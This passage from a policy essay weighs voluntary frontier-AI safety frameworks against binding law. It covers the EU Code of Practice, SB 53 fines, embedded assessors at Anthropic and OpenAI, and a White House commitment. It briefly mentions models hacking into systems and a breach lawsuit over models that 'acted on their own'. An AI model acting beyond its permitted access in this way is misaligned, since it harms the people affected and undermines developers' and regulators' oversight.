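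The European Union gives companies less freedom over what to promise. Its AI Act places duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes one way to meet them. A developer that signs the Code's safety chapter must write a framework that defines measurable levels of risk, sets out how the developer will decide whether a risk is acceptable, and provides for outside evaluation in most cases. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused, but a company that doesn't sign must still satisfy the Act another way.

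SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, an amount OpenAI takes in about every 20 minutes at its reported revenue of $6.7 billion a quarter. The EU can impose much larger fines, up to 3% of a developer's yearly worldwide turnover, which for OpenAI would be around $800 million at the same rate of revenue. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission could not impose these fines until August 2026, so there has been little time to see how it uses them.

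### Whether penalties lead companies to promise less

A developer that faces fines for breaking its own framework has a reason to write a vaguer one. OpenAI's defence of GPT-5.3-Codex shows how unclear wording can help a developer defend itself against an accusation.

The evidence fits this but does not prove it. Anthropic removed its language about pausing in February 2026, less than two months after SB 53 took effect. But Karnofsky had started arguing for the change before California passed the law, and xAI's weaker framework of August 2025 also predates its passage. Companies evidently back away from strict promises even with no prospect of a fine, so it is hard to tell how much the law contributes.

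Penalties could also make companies less candid. New York's employers had reason to keep bad audits to themselves, and a developer might likewise stop looking for failures that it would have to explain to a prosecutor. In August 2026, however, Anthropic disclosed the eleven-month gap in its biological-weapons filters, although SB 53 had been in force for the last few of those months. This is a single case, and Anthropic had publicly committed to publishing regular risk reports, but the disclosure suggests that fines on this scale do not always stop a company from reporting its failures.

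Legislators can limit the incentive to promise less by specifying what a framework must contain, as the EU's Code does. A company can then choose how to meet each requirement but can't leave it out. But officials have to decide what to include, and a list written in 2025 may omit dangers that matter in 2026.

*OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI wanted tougher rules in a law it had originally opposed. The breach may have changed the company's mind, or it may have expected tougher rules anyway and wanted to help write them. It would also benefit from a law that imposed the same costs on its rivals.

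### Embedded assessors and a "morally binding" pledge

Anthropic and OpenAI have each let outside researchers work inside the company, under arrangements from the autumn of 2026 that fall between a voluntary framework and a law. Anthropic described its terms in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), and OpenAI described its terms in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026).

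| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Assessors | Six staff from METR | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed for each organisation |
| Limits on publication | Anthropic can't veto a report but can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay |

This access should make some kinds of performative compliance much harder. Someone with an employee's access, for example, might have noticed the gap in Anthropic's filters. METR staff could also compare a report's conclusions with the evidence behind them. That would have helped with Anthropic's February report, which METR judged poorly supported.

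Even a publication delay of a few weeks could still hold back a critical finding until after a launch. OpenAI, for example, released Astra 27 days after its first warning about the model. Redactions are sometimes necessary to protect security, but readers can't tell whether a redaction has removed a trade secret or the most worrying result. The arrangements are also voluntary, so the companies could end them or decline to renew them.

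Anthropic compares its assessors to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. The two are more alike in access than in authority. Bank examiners work for an agency that can order a bank to change, whereas METR can only report what it finds. Its reports would have more force if a state could use them to prove that a developer had broken its framework. Outside scrutiny would then lead to penalties, and in the formal model of proxy compliance, combining the two reduces harm.

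On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to the White House's "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that its four points include internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, and enough authority for oversight staff to stop models from hacking into systems. They also include independent assessments and an independent board committee to review progress.

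Several of these points address real weaknesses. Ethics staff have complained for years that they lack authority, and the 2023 White House pledges did not require a board committee. But the administration announced no way to enforce the new pledges. President Trump called them "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, described the agreement as a start.

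In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls the commitment in many ways a positive step that leaves other questions unanswered. By Floridi's test, the commitment looks more like a substitute for law than a draft of one. It assigns tasks to named companies, which counts in its favour, but nothing ties it to a later statute, because Trump continues to oppose federal legislation and Congress is deadlocked. It is too recent for anyone to have measured an effect.

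The US government had taken a much blunter measure that June, when it ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. A suspension affects the system itself, regardless of what the developer has promised or what its assessors are allowed to publish. Of all the measures here, it had the most immediate effect on whether people could use a model. But an order like this does not make the model safer, and it gives other developers little guidance unless officials explain which safeguards they would have accepted.

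### Arguments for and against mandates

Competition is a good reason to replace voluntary frameworks with binding ones. Anthropic's main argument against pausing unilaterally was that less careful rivals would keep developing AI, and a rule that applied to every developer would largely answer that argument. However, a state or national law has limited reach over developers abroad, so companies could still make the same argument about rivals in China.

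Governments can also obtain information that volunteers can't. The reporters who revealed in September that OpenAI staff had raised security concerns months before the Hugging Face breach relied on company emails they had managed to see. A subpoena can compel a company to hand over such records. King and Lenox could test the chemical industry's claims only because a law made every plant report its releases, including plants whose owners had never joined the programme. Researchers have no comparable data for AI, and requiring companies to report incidents and test results in a standard form might help them more than another set of principles.

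Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. The lawsuits against OpenAI will partly test how well liability works. In one, a class action over the Hugging Face breach, the plaintiffs' lawyers argue that the company can't excuse itself by saying that its models acted on their own. Anthropic has warned potential investors about "significant and unpredictable legal claims", so its leaders have at least had to consider the cost. An advantage of liability is that officials don't need to know in advance which safeguard will work. However, it is poorly suited to the worst outcomes, because a company couldn't pay for the damage caused by a pandemic.

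Opponents of mandates can point out how quickly the field changes. Anthropic has revised its policy far more often than a legislature could have. A law requiring the security standard that Karnofsky found too narrow could have kept the whole industry working on the wrong measures.

Lobbying can also weaken binding laws, as when industry groups helped to narrow New York's definition of a hiring tool and to water down SB 53. Floridi's warning about false comfort applies to weak laws too, and companies may treat the legal minimum as all they need to do. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, described SB 53's minimum as little more than adopting a safety plan of one's choice and being honest about it. However, this is an argument against a badly designed law, and voluntary frameworks usually set no minimum.

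Industry self-regulation can be combined with binding law. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American nuclear operators set up their own institute to inspect plants and share good practice. King and Lenox cite Joseph Rees, who credits the institute with reducing the risk of accidents. It knew the industry well, but it also had the backing of a federal regulator. It twice passed its assessments to that regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. AI developers might cooperate less readily, because the nuclear operators were few and barely competed with each other.

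A similar division of labour for AI would leave most technical details to developers. The law would require them to report incidents, admit independent assessors and give the unredacted findings to a regulator with the power to stop a release. California already has part of this, and Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, that the state's choices could influence other governments. The embedded assessors have some of the access such a law would require. But METR's staff are at Anthropic by invitation, and neither they nor the other assessors can order a company to delay a model.
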